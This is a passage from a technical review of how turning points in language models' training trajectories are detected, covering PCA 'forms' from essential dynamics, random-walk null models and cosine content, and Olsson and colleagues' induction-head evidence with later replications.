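| PC1 and PC2 | Vertex with radius 0.1 | (0, −0.1) |
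| PC1 and PC3 | Vertex with radius 0.1 | (0, −0.1) |
| PC2 and PC3 | The path stops and turns back | (0, 0) |

All three plots have a feature at the same step, and the centres of the circles differ by 0.1 on axes that span five units. Anyone reading the centres off a plot would probably conclude that the plots share one, but the difference is as large as the circles' radius. The parabola bends sharply without orbiting anything, and any circle that fits a sharp bend has its centre close to the bend.

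Such a centre may still be meaningful. In the invented run with one changeover, where half the tokens improve early and half late, the path has a sharp corner at checkpoint 3. The search procedure counts sharp corners as cusps, so it would place a form there. That point describes a model that has learned the early tokens and none of the late ones, which is a sensible description of a milestone. But it is just the model's own output at that checkpoint, so the circle adds no information.

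A usable tolerance would have to limit how many training steps may separate the features in the three plots and how far apart the centres may lie, relative to the radius as well as the size of the plot. Hoogland and colleagues do something similar for their other indicator of stages, the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which estimates how complex a model is from the shape of the loss surface around a checkpoint. They look for plateaus in the LLC curve, acknowledge that its slope does not always reach exactly zero, and count a stretch as flat if its slope is below a set threshold. They give no comparable threshold for forms, so it is hard to say how many forms a curve with no stages would produce.

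Unlike contact with a sphere, the vertices in the three plots depend on how the three axes are oriented, because each plot flattens the path in a different direction. Anything that rotates the principal components, including a different spacing of checkpoints, can move a vertex to another step or remove it.

### What the authors' checks support

The paper defends its forms in three ways. One is that they coincide across the three plots, whereas a smoothing artefact in one plot would be unlikely to appear in the other two. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the plots pair up the same three scores, so each score appears in two of them. If PC2 and PC3 both turn at about the same step, the path doubles back in their shared plot and usually bends near that step in the other two. In that case, the evidence is only that two scores turned together.

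The second defence is a set of coordinate checks. The authors set aside the scores that are nearly stationary at a form and compare the remaining ones with the centre they had inferred:

| Run and step | Component | Model's score | Centre's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 34,500 | PC3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression, 106,100 | PC1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression, 168,900 | PC2 | 68 | 63 |
| Language, 7,000 | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
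| Language, 17,700 | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language, 17,700 | PC2 | 33 | 33 |

The agreement is good, but it tests only equation 28. These are the scores that are still moving, so the closer they come to the centre's coordinate, the more clearly they violate equation 29.

Most of the agreement would also occur without a form. The centre of any osculating circle lies on the line at right angles to the curve. If one score in a plot is stationary and the other is moving, that line runs parallel to the stationary score's axis, so the centre shares the moving score's value. This holds at every such point, whether or not it is a vertex. At each regression form in the table, two scores are nearly stationary and one is moving, so the match is almost automatic. The slanted parabola above would pass the same check perfectly. The second language form is a harder test because two scores are moving. One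 matches and the other differs by 10, a root-mean-square difference of about 0.1 logits per token.

The last and best defence is that, once they have a centre, the authors compute the form potential from the unsmoothed outputs and plot it over training. The curves have flat bottoms that last for thousands of steps, which the authors regard as evidence for a form by definition. The distances involve no smoothing, so the Gaussian kernel cannot have created the flat stretches, although it did help to choose the centre.

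However, the helix has a flat bottom at every point. Its squared distance from Q = (−1, 0, 0) is 4 at t = 0 and only 4.08 at t = 1, by which time the path has covered a length of 1.4. A model that changes slowly will also stay at a nearly constant distance from any fixed point, whatever the shape of its path. The flat stretches that the paper lists for the regression run grow from 10,000 steps around step 34,500 to 40,000 steps around step 168,900, as one would expect if learning were simply slowing down. It would help to plot the potential against the distance travelled instead of the training step, and to draw the same curves for centres fitted at arbitrary checkpoints. If those curves were equally flat, the flat bottoms would not be evidence of milestones.

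Several PC scores still change direction at nearly the same time in the unsmoothed data, and the model's distance from the fitted centre stays roughly constant for a while. These observations are a fair reason to examine those checkpoints by other means, but they do not establish that the model was moving around a function or that the centre is something the model was learning.

According to the companion post, forms need "many more sanity checks", and there seems to be no published reply or repaired definition. A later version of the paper, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, takes its stage boundaries from the LLC curve and does not include essential dynamics among the four steps of its method. Later work still uses PCA of trajectories, but without fitted centres. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*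 (2025) projects known solutions to the regression task into the same space as the models' trajectories and uses them as reference points. A trajectory that approaches one of these points is approaching a function that the researchers specified in advance, so the comparison doesn't depend on curvature. The method requires a task whose solutions somebody can write down, and nobody has a list of solutions for ordinary text.

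## What PCA shows when nothing develops

Without such a list, anyone who finds a turning point in a language model's trajectory needs another standard of comparison. The obvious one is a *null model*, a process with no stages. If PCA produces the same curve for that process, the curve is not evidence of stages. The usual null model is a random walk, in which each step is a random displacement independent of earlier steps.

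### Why a random walk looks purposeful

A random walk in a plane wanders and crosses its own path, but PCA makes a random walk in many dimensions look directed. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* plots several random walks in their top two components. The five-dimensional walk still looks random, 250 points of a 25-dimensional walk look suspiciously non-random, and the 500-dimensional walk seems to head toward a destination.

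This happens because two random displacements in a space of very many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. If every step has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the positions after s and t steps is very nearly |s − t|, whichever random directions the walk takes. These distances determine the PC scores apart from their signs, so all long walks in enough dimensions have nearly the same scores, up to sign.

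A short calculation gives these scores. Let time run from 0 to 1. The dot product of the positions at times s and t, measured from the start, is min(s, t), because only the steps that both positions share contribute to it. A PC score f averages zero over the run and satisfies

λ f(s) = ∫ min(s, t) f(t) dt + constant,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and λ is the component's variance. Differentiating once shows that λ f′(s) is the integral of f from s to 1, which is zero at both ends of the run. Differentiating again gives λ f″ = −f. The solutions are

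f(t) = cos(kπt), with λ = 1/(π²k²), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Since the numbers 1/k² add up to π²/6, component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three shares are 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the same result with matrices. In its simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores mostly differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The steps can have any distribution with a mean of zero and a finite covariance, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the last one, does not change the shares in a long enough walk.

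Training steps are not independent, but PCA also produces waves from data that merely change slowly, as Shinn demonstrated in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) compare PCA to a low-pass filter in their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, because the most efficient description of a smooth signal uses its slowest waves. They add that jPCA, a variant that looks for rotations, has found rotations in data that contained none, which is a concern for a method that looks for orbits. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) describes a similar problem in economics with series whose values depend on their past values.

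### A vertex halfway through

A component's amplitude is proportional to the square root of its variance, so the amplitudes fall as 1, ½, ⅓. In units of PC1's amplitude, and with θ running from 0 to π over the walk, the scores are

PC1 = cos θ, PC2 = ½ cos 2θ, PC3 = ⅓ cos 3θ.

Curves of this kind, with a cosine on each axis, are called *Lissajous curves*. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, the first plot is the curve

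PC2 = PC1² − ½.

This curve is an upside-down, shifted copy of the parabola that Hoogland and colleagues use to illustrate a vertex. It has a vertex at θ = π/2, exactly halfway through the walk.

The same formulas give the shape of the path at that moment in all three plots:

| Plot | Shape halfway through | Centre of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | Vertex with radius ½ | (0, 0) |
| PC2 and PC3 | Vertex with radius ½ | (0, 0) |
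| PC1 and PC3 | Inflection: the path runs straight through (0, 0) | None |

So two of the three plots have a vertex at the same time, and their centres agree exactly. Anyone who looked only at those two plots would report a form centred on the average of the whole run.

The walk also passes the coordinate check that Hoogland and colleagues apply to their forms. At the halfway point, PC2 is stationary, while PC1 and PC3 are still moving and both equal 0, matching the centre's coordinates. The match is closer than at the second language form, where two scores were also still moving. Only the plot of PC1 against PC3 distinguishes the walk from their forms, because the centre lies on the path there, and a circle cannot be centred on the path it is supposed to surround.

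The form potential, which is the squared distance from the inferred centre, separates the two cases a little better. The walk's squared distance from its average position in the full space is proportional to 1/12 + (t − ½)². This rises by 12 per cent within a tenth of the run on either side of the midpoint, so the bottom of the curve is round instead of flat.

A different noise process does produce a flat one. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, every step combines a random displacement with a pull towards a fixed point, and the pull moves the walker a fraction α of the way there. In a few dimensions, the walker keeps returning to the point. In very many dimensions it never does, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show. The random steps carry it outwards until the pull balances them, at a distance of

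1/√(α(2 − α))

step lengths. With α = 0.001, a walker that starts at the fixed point reaches this distance, about 22 step lengths, after roughly 500 steps. From then on it wanders over a sphere. Its squared distance from the centre stays flat for as long as the process runs, although it is neither circling nor learning anything. This null model is relevant because several theoretical papers describe stochastic gradient descent near a minimum as approximately this process.

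### The published variances

The shares that Hoogland and colleagues report for their two main runs look like this beside the random walk's:

| Component | Random walk | Language model | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| PC2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| PC3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Three components describe 78 per cent of the language model's movement in a 10,000-dimensional space, but a random walk, which has no stages, would give figures close to the model's. If unstructured noise made up another 8 per cent of the variance, the walk's shares would be 0.56, 0.14 and 0.06.

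The language model was learning, since its test loss fell by more than four nats over the run. The comparison shows only that the variances contain no sign of how that learning was divided into stages.

The regression run fits the random walk less well, with a PC2 share only about half the expected size. Adding a steady drift in one direction would raise PC1's share and shrink the others roughly in proportion, so PC2 would stay at about 2.25 times PC3. In the regression run, the ratio is nearer 1.6. This mismatch isn't evidence of stages, though, because a model that approached a single solution ever more slowly would also have most of its variance on PC1.

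The benchmark of 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07 assumes that the walk covers the same squared distance, on average, between every two neighbouring checkpoints. If it doesn't, the calculation is the same as for a vibrating string with fixed ends and uneven weight, where the weight corresponds to the squared distance covered between checkpoints. For the same walk, if half of the checkpoints come from the first tenth and half from the rest, the expected shares are 0.69, 0.12 and 0.05, and PC2 turns back when the walk is 40 per cent complete instead of halfway through.

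A model that slows down during training has the same effect, even if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. If nine tenths of the squared movement happens in the first half of training, the shares are again 0.69, 0.12 and 0.05, and PC2 turns a third of the way through. A turning point can therefore be an artefact even if it isn't in the middle of the run.

The expected shares also depend on whether PCA subtracts the mean. Without this centring, they are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.03 for a walk that starts at zero. The language model's shares are much closer to the centred values, which is further evidence that the analysis subtracted the mean.

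Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with real training runs, using the models' parameters instead of their outputs. One model was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, which they first projected at random into 30,000 dimensions. The variances of its principal components generally matched those of a random walk, except that PC1's was much larger. Over 1,500 steps in the middle of training, its path looked almost identical to a random walk's, except that the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards. The finished network classified 71 per cent of its validation images correctly, so a network can look like a random walk under PCA while it is learning a great deal.

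A component that explains little of the variance can still be meaningful. In the later study *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, the first two components of a joint analysis explain only 27.5 per cent of the variance, but the second correlates with the difference between two known solutions to the task.

### Cosine content

Protein researchers met this problem first. Their simulations are often too short for a large molecule to visit all the shapes it can take. *Principal component analysis and long time protein dynamics* (Balsera, Wriggers and colleagues, 1996) argues that PCA therefore cannot identify a protein's slow motions in the way its users had hoped. It supports this with simulations of the protein actin and with a model that PCA could in principle recover exactly.

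Hess explained what PCA was finding instead. In *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion* (2000), he showed that the leading components of a high-dimensional random walk are cosines and that those of simulated proteins resemble them. What looks like a slow, coordinated motion may thus be a molecule that has only begun to diffuse. In *Convergence of sampling in protein simulations* (2002), he used the resemblance as a test. The *cosine content* of component k is

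c_k = (2/T) · [∫ cos(kπt/T) p_k(t) dt]² / ∫ p_k(t)² dt,

where T is the length of the run, p_k(t) is the PC score and both integrals run from 0 to T. The value is 1 if the score is exactly the cosine that a random walk would produce, and 0 if it has no overlap with that cosine. For checkpoints, sums replace the integrals. A value near 1 in the first few components is a warning that the simulation may have sampled little more than diffusion.

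The test carries over to training runs, but a high cosine content does not prove that nothing developed. The earlier example of a run with one changeover has two distinct stages, because half the tokens improve first and the other half later. With closely spaced checkpoints, its PC1 score is a straight line and its PC2 score is a V, and both have a cosine content of 96/π⁴, or 0.986. The variance of PC1 is four times that of PC2, as it is for a random walk.

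With more stages, the resemblance becomes exact. Suppose a model learns many equal groups of tokens strictly one after another, with a checkpoint saved after each group. The steps between checkpoints all have the same length, and they are at right angles to one another because each changes the losses of different tokens. These same two properties produced the random walk's cosines, so PCA draws the same curves for this run, which consists entirely of stages, as for a random walk, which has none. Cosines indicate that the steps are similar in size and keep taking new directions, but finding out whether those directions are meaningful requires examining the tokens.

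A low cosine content is just as ambiguous. A score that decays exponentially, shrinking by a factor of about 150 over the run, has a PC1 cosine content of only 0.69, even though the run only approaches one solution gradually.

Protein researchers have also disputed the inference that cosine-shaped projections indicate noise. In *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, Palese (2015) re-examined it using simulations of a small copper-carrying protein. He designed the simulations to have a high cosine content, then analysed the correlations between the protein's movements instead of relying on the shape of the projections. The equivalent for language models is to check whether the tokens with large weights in a component have anything in common.

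### Corners and circles from processing

The choice of checkpoints and the smoothing can produce special points even when the underlying path is regular. For example, the random walk's parabola is smooth everywhere. If we draw it by joining 201 evenly timed points, the line turns by 1.8 degrees at the midpoint. The turn grows to 25 degrees with 15 points and to 71 degrees with 5, which looks like a corner.

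Hoogland and colleagues suspect this effect in the earlier work by Olsson's group. They write that the apparent sharp point in those plots is a smooth vertex in their own run, which they sampled more often. The two groups trained different models, so the explanation is plausible but the comparison doesn't test it directly. A direct test would be to plot one run twice, first with all its checkpoints and then with only a few.

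Logarithmic spacing concentrates the problem late in training. If each checkpoint has twice the step number of the previous one, the last interval covers half of all training and the one before it a quarter. The plot then shows any gradual change of direction during those three quarters as a single corner at the second-to-last checkpoint.

Smoothing has the opposite effect on real corners, and it determines the size of the circles that essential dynamics then finds. Suppose a path is V-shaped, with arms at 45 degrees, so that its vertical direction reverses in an instant. A Gaussian kernel rounds the point of the V. If the path moves a distance σ along the horizontal axis during one standard deviation of the kernel, the osculating circle at the vertex of the rounded bend has a radius of 1.25σ, and its centre lies 2.05σ above the original corner. The circle's radius is therefore set by the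 kernel, not the model, and doubles when the kernel's width doubles.

The language model's kernel widens during training, so if the path rounded two identical corners at the same speed, one at the beginning and one after step 30,000, their circles would differ in size by a factor of 3.2.

Smoothing can also remove vertices. Two gentle bends of equal strength in the same direction merge into one if they are less than two standard deviations of the kernel apart. Smoothing also turns random jitter into a series of shallow bends, each with its own vertex. Repeating the analysis with half the kernel width would expose many such cases, because the centre of a rounded corner would move to half its former distance from the path.

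### The authors' reply

Hoogland and colleagues anticipated most of these objections. They accept Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and acknowledge that a turning point alone is not evidence of an important event. But they also warn that cosine-like scores during one part of training can dominate the plot and the explained variance, and hide other parts that look quite different. They therefore plot each score against training time, beside the scores of a simulated random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. In both the language and the regression run, many of the scores resemble the random walk's only during certain stages.

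This check is sensible, but a random walk with equal steps is too weak a null model. Models usually change more slowly as training goes on, and a walk with shrinking steps doesn't produce regular cosines either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that their models' paths over the whole of training resembled a random walk with exponentially decaying steps. A fairer null model would keep the measured distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and randomise only the direction of each step. Running hundreds of such walks through the same PCA, smoothing and search for vertices would show how often forms appear by chance.

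The authors interpret only features that occur in all three plots, and the random walk supports this rule better than their own argument does. In a vibrating string, however uneven its weight, the points at rest in one mode always lie between those of the next. For a random walk, this means that PC1 never turns back, PC2 turns once, and PC3 turns twice, once before PC2 does and once after. Shrinking steps and uneven checkpoints cannot change this order, so PC2 and PC3 cannot reverse at the same time in a free random walk with enough dimensions.

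By this rule, some of the published forms differ from the null model. PC2 and PC3 both have a turning point near step 7,000 of the language run, and PC1 turns near steps 34,500 and 168,900 of the regression run. These cases exclude only the simplest kind of noise, because the paper does not define how near a turning point must be to count, and a random walk that is pulled towards a fixed point can also reverse on PC1. At step 17,700 of the language run, which the paper associates with induction patterns, only PC3 turns, as it would twice in any random walk.

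## Turning points in 34 language models

A trajectory can also be compared with that of a real model that goes through the same training but cannot make the transition in question. Olsson and colleagues had such models in 2022, two years before Hoogland's group brought essential dynamics to neural networks. The claim that a language model's loss trajectory turns when induction heads form comes from Olsson's study, done at the AI company Anthropic.

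According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first noticed the transition as a bump in the average loss of a two-layer model, not through PCA. He then had the idea of looking at which aspects of the per-token losses changed most across the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning.

### The models

The study covers several series of transformers:

- small attention-only models with one to six layers;
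- small models of the same depths that also contain MLPs, which are blocks that process each position separately;
- six full-scale models, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion;
- one- and two-layer models with smeared keys, each paired with an ordinary control model.

The team also trained small models on internet books alone to see whether the dataset mattered. The paper doesn't break down its total of 34 models, but 12 small models, 12 more trained on books, 6 full-scale models and 4 in the smeared-key experiment would add up to 34.

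The small models trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens. The team saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. For the full-scale models, it used checkpoints at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling up to 131,072, plus one or two from the end of training, for a total of 14 or 15.

Each model was trained only once, so the study has no data on how much the date of the transition varies between random seeds. Models with the same dataset also received the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have made many of them change at once. This explanation is unlikely because the models trained on books went through the transition in the same way.

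### A date chosen in advance

In the models with more than one layer, the trajectory turns abruptly in the window when induction heads appear and the gain from context rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. The paper describes this turn as the main departure from its models' basic path.

They chose this window from the derivative of the in-context learning score and then highlighted it on the PCA plots, so PCA confirmed a date they already had. The paper doesn't describe a blind test, in which someone would mark the turns without knowing the window, or a fixed rule for what counts as a turn.

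Its main account puts the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while its section on model details puts the transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models. These ranges overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion, so checking a trajectory against the window requires knowing which models the window comes from.

Other measurements also suggest that this transition is important. Before it, a model's loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of a text, while afterwards the loss keeps falling. The loss curves of the small models also diverge from that of a one-layer model at about this time.

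The authors add that the loss curve is convex throughout training except in the window, where its descent becomes steeper instead of levelling off. This cannot be true of every model, because they also report an unexplained spike in the loss of the six-layer model with MLPs.

### The model that does not turn

One-layer models are the most useful comparison in the study because they trained on the same data with the same schedule but cannot form induction heads. Their trajectories do not make the turn, their loss curves have no bump, and context never improves their predictions much.

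This is stronger evidence than the matching dates. The random walks discussed earlier also turn, halfway through if their steps are equal and sooner if the steps shrink. The small models turn between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through training, which could fit a walk whose steps shrink quickly. But the steps of one-layer models presumably shrink during training too, and their paths on the same plot do not turn, so shrinking steps are not enough to produce this particular turn.

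The models share the same axes, and ten of the twelve small models have more than one layer, so the plot could miss a change of direction that only the one-layer models make. The result shows that one-layer models do not make the turn that deeper models make, but they may still have turning points of their own. A separate PCA of a one-layer run would show whether they do, and it might well find a vertex, since PCA finds one in so many processes.

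A one-layer model cannot combine the outputs of attention heads in different layers for any purpose, so comparing it with deeper models cannot separate copying from other abilities that need two layers.

Aoyama and colleagues later trained two-layer models on contexts of different lengths and found that induction heads never formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. These short-context models offer a closer comparison because they have enough layers to copy, but their contexts contain too few repeats for them to learn to do it. If their trajectories did not turn, depth alone could not explain the turn in the other models.

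### Smeared keys

The smeared keys described earlier let a single layer do the copying. In place of the usual key k_j at position j, each head h uses

k′_j = σ(α_h) k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) k_{j−1},

where α_h is a number learned during training and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. At σ = 1 the head behaves normally. At σ = 0 it sees only the previous token's key.

If induction heads are the main cause of the gain from context, the whole improvement should come earlier in the two-layer model and should appear for the first time in the one-layer model. If they are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The reported results fit the first prediction.

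The smeared-key models trained exactly as their controls did, so neither the data nor the schedule can explain the shift. But the evidence is limited to very small models. The main text mentions an earlier transition in "two-layer and larger models", but the model details list only one- and two-layer versions.

The smeared-key experiment supports the link between induction heads and in-context learning, but it does not directly support a link between either of them and the shape of the PCA trajectory. The text reports the smeared-key results as changes in in-context learning and does not report where the trajectories turn. The appendix describes the loss matrices only for the twelve small models and the six full-scale ones. The smeared-key trajectories would be a good test, because the turn should appear in the one-layer model and come earlier in the two-layer model.

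### Tying the loss change to single heads

A turn in the trajectory does not identify the part of the network that caused it. To make that connection, Olsson and colleagues calculate a *before-and-after vector* for each small model. They subtract the loss vector at the start of the window from the one at the end and scale the difference to length 1:

b = (L_end − L_start) / |L_end − L_start|.

They then remove a single head h, measure how the losses change, and take the dot product of the two changes:

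score(h) = b · (L_without h − L_intact).

A negative score means that removing the head partly reverses what happened in the window. The induction heads have negative scores.

The three invented tokens from the start of this report illustrate the calculation. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the loss on "of" stays the same, the loss on "leys" falls by 4 nats and the loss on "Potter" rises by 4. Scaled to length 1, the before-and-after vector is (0, −0.71, 0.71). If removing a head raises the loss on "of" by 1 and on "leys" by 2, and lowers it on "Potter" by 1, the score is −1.41 − 0.71 = −2.12. Complete reversal would give −5.66, so removing this head undoes 37.5 per cent of the change. The higher loss on "of" does not affect the score, because the loss on "of" did not change between the checkpoints.

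How the team removes a head affects that head's score. They first run the intact model and save all its attention patterns. They then run the model again with the tested head's output set to zero, while forcing every head to use its saved pattern. Previous-token heads contribute to copying mainly by supplying the information that directs the induction head's attention, and the saved patterns preserve that contribution. A previous-token head can therefore have a score near zero even if the circuit could not work without it.

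Another problem is that the before-and-after vector covers everything the model learned in the window, including gradual improvements that had begun earlier and would have continued anyway. Any head that helps with the predictions that were gradually improving will have a negative score too. Because the vector runs straight from one end of the window to the other, it measures the total change rather than the change of direction. Subtracting the movement the model was already making before the window would isolate the turn better.

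Some results remain unexplained. The six-layer attention-only model has a head that develops in the second half of training and is not an induction head, yet removing it has much the same effect as reversing the transition. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changes the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Removing heads of other kinds usually increases the measured gain from context. The suggested explanation is that removing them damages ordinary prediction, which leaves more for copying to contribute.

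They did not run these tests on the full-scale models. Each removal requires a pass over 10,000 texts at every checkpoint, and larger models have more heads, so the total compute grows with about the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters. For the large models, the link between the turn and particular heads is therefore inferred from timing and from the resemblance to small models.

### Changes in the training schedule

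Some events in a training run have nothing to do with what the model has just learned. The *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, usually starts low and increases during a warm-up. *Weight decay* steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. A change in either can alter the path of a model, so the dates of these changes matter:

| Event | Billions of tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up ends | 1.5 | Small |
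| Induction heads form | About 1 to 3 | Small, with at least two layers |
| Tokens per step increase | Apparently between 2.1 and 4.3 | 24 and 40 layers |
| Window in the main account | About 2.5 to 5 | More than one layer |
| Weight decay is cut | About 5 | Small |

The paper's main text states that the window does not appear to match any scheduled change. The model details qualify this, noting that the warm-up overlaps with the transition in the small models. The warm-up ends within those models' transition range of 1 to 3 billion tokens.

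The warm-up alone cannot have caused the turn, since the one-layer models went through it without turning, and smeared keys moved the transition without any change in the schedule. But the warm-up may well have affected when the turn happened. Aoyama's formula for when induction heads form provides a rough check. The small models used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, or roughly 128 sequences. With these values, the formula predicts that induction heads form at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson's group observed. The formula does not include the warm-up, and small early updates would delay any kind of learning. The comparison is loose because the context is four times as long as in Pythia and the two groups define the time of formation differently.

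The cut in weight decay came at step 4,750, after the transition in the small models. It produces a slight deviation at that step in every small model's loss curve. The effect is more prominent in a measure calculated directly from the weights, the trace of a matrix that describes how well a head matches the current token with the predecessors of earlier ones. The curves for this trace bend distinctly at the cut. The larger effect is not surprising, since weight decay acts on the weights.

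The paper does not report whether the PCA trajectories also bend at this step. It calls the earlier turn the main deviation, so any bend at the cut is probably smaller. This is a missed opportunity, because the cut has a known date and a known cause outside the model. A bend there would show directly how strongly a trajectory reacts to the schedule, and how large a turn must be before anyone should attribute it to learning.

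The paper mentions the increase in tokens per step only to explain why equal step numbers stop corresponding to equal token counts in the two largest models. The counts agree up to step 2,048, or 2.1 billion tokens, so the increase apparently came between that checkpoint and the next. That interval overlaps with the window in the main account. The other models turn without such an increase, so it cannot be the general cause of the turning points, but it makes the dates for the 24- and 40-layer models harder to interpret.

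### Dating a turn with 15 checkpoints

The paper's caveat about having only 15 points in time applies to the full-scale models, and it is serious because few of their checkpoints fall near the transition. In the four smaller full-scale models, the checkpoints around the transition are at 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only the one at 4.3 billion lies inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The two largest models have at most one checkpoint in that window.

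No plot of these checkpoints can show when in the window the turn comes or how abrupt it is.

With this spacing, a random walk would also turn at the checkpoint inside the window, a coincidence the paper does not discuss. If a model changed by about the same amount between each checkpoint and the next, always in new directions, its path would turn halfway through the list of checkpoints, as a random walk does. With 15 checkpoints, halfway is the eighth, at step 4,096 or 4.3 billion tokens. The full-scale models share one PCA, so the calculation applies only if they follow similar paths, which the paper reports they do.

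The shallowest full-scale model has four layers, so this series has no one-layer model for comparison. A turn at the expected point in training is therefore weak evidence in these plots. The small models support the claim much better because they have about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens and include one-layer models plotted on the same axes.

Better resolution would not solve the other problem the authors raise, a shared cause. Larger models have more heads and could simultaneously develop several mechanisms that combine layers. Above a certain size, the other mechanisms might contribute more to the turn than induction heads do. The authors think their evidence is stronger for the transition than for the end of training.

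### Replications

The first replications appeared with the paper, as comments from outside researchers. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found the same circuit in two-layer attention-only models. Replacing the attention of a previous-token head with perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference caused by removing the head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65 per cent, and matching two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10 per cent. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These results confirm that the heads exist and how they work, but they do not test when the heads form during training.

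Few public model series include the early checkpoints needed to test the timing. OLMo's first checkpoint, for example, comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late. Most later work therefore uses Pythia or trains new models.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and small GPT-2 models of their own. Prefix-matching scores rose suddenly, and the in-context learning score improved afterwards. Aoyama and Wilcox place the transition at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia and 64 million in the GPT-2 models, which were trained with smaller batches.

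They also trained two-layer models with a penalty on the attention pattern that induction heads use. Prefix-matching scores stayed close to zero, and the in-context learning score was lower. The experiment supports the causal link by making the heads harder to form, rather than easier as smeared keys do.

Their paper is mainly about another turning point in token losses. A word's *surprisal* is the same quantity as a per-token loss, but for a whole word. Surprisals help predict how long people take to read each word, and their predictive power rises early in training and later falls. Aoyama and Wilcox found that it peaks at about the same time as the transition, even though the timing varies widely between models. This held in three of four collections of reading times.

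The comparison is useful because the peak is defined without PCA or the in-context learning score. But the peak is not specific to induction heads, because the fit to human reading times also starts to decline in one-layer models, which cannot form them. Attention heads that follow grammatical relations between words emerge during the same early period. Aoyama and Wilcox treat both kinds of head as signs of one transition, which makes the worry about a shared cause more concrete.

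Experiments on simpler tasks suggest the opposite. Muşat and colleagues reduced a small transformer to 19 parameters and tested whether the three that make up the induction head depend on the rest. When they trained those three without the others, the head formed just as early or slightly earlier. In this setting, at least, no other mechanism has to develop before the induction head.

Aoyama and colleagues also address the problem of single runs. They trained six combinations of batch and context size with three random seeds each, and the date varied little between seeds, so dates should be comparable across models even when each has trained only once. In the same experiments, the share of repeated tokens that a model predicted correctly always rose after the prefix-matching score did. Accuracy counts a prediction only when the right token ranks first, so it misses earlier improvements in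 that token's rank. Loss vectors have an advantage over accuracy scores because losses reflect these improvements sooner.

Some results suggest that in-context learning continues to develop after the turn. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models over eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. *Function-vector heads*, which represent the task illustrated by the examples in a prompt, appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Accuracy on tasks with a few examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. A mechanism that strengthens so gradually may not produce a turn in a trajectory.

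The most finely sampled replication is in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). The public Pythia checkpoints were too sparse, so the team retrained the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They measured how strongly the losses on different tokens vary together under small changes to the model's parameters. Right after the induction scores of certain heads began to rise, the losses on repeated tokens became more strongly linked to one another, while links involving unrepeated tokens showed no such change. This connects the heads to the expected tokens, but the team had to divide the tokens into repeated and unrepeated beforehand.

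None of these studies repeated the PCA, and nobody seems to have published a version of Olsson's joint plot for an open series. The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart for a good one. Much of the transition falls between the neighbouring checkpoints at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, so any turn would look like a single corner. A retrained model with a checkpoint every 100 steps would allow a proper test, especially alongside a one-layer model and a two-layer model trained on very short contexts.

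## One small language model measured in several ways

Hoogland and colleagues' 2024 language model already had checkpoints closer together than that, one every 10 steps. They measured the training run separately with essential dynamics, the local learning coefficient (LLC), and scores for particular abilities and attention heads, so readers can check whether the turning points of essential dynamics occur when induction heads form.

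### The run

The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs, chosen to match the small models that Olsson's group studied. It has 3,355,016 parameters. About 527,000 are in the attention layers, while 84 per cent of the total only convert tokens and positions into vectors, or vectors back into token scores. The tokenizer uses GPT-2's vocabulary cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000, so it splits many ordinary words into pieces.

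Training ran for 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Each step used 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant, so this model, unlike Olsson's small models, had no warm-up whose effects could be confused with learning. The original analysis used a single random seed.

### What the LLC measures

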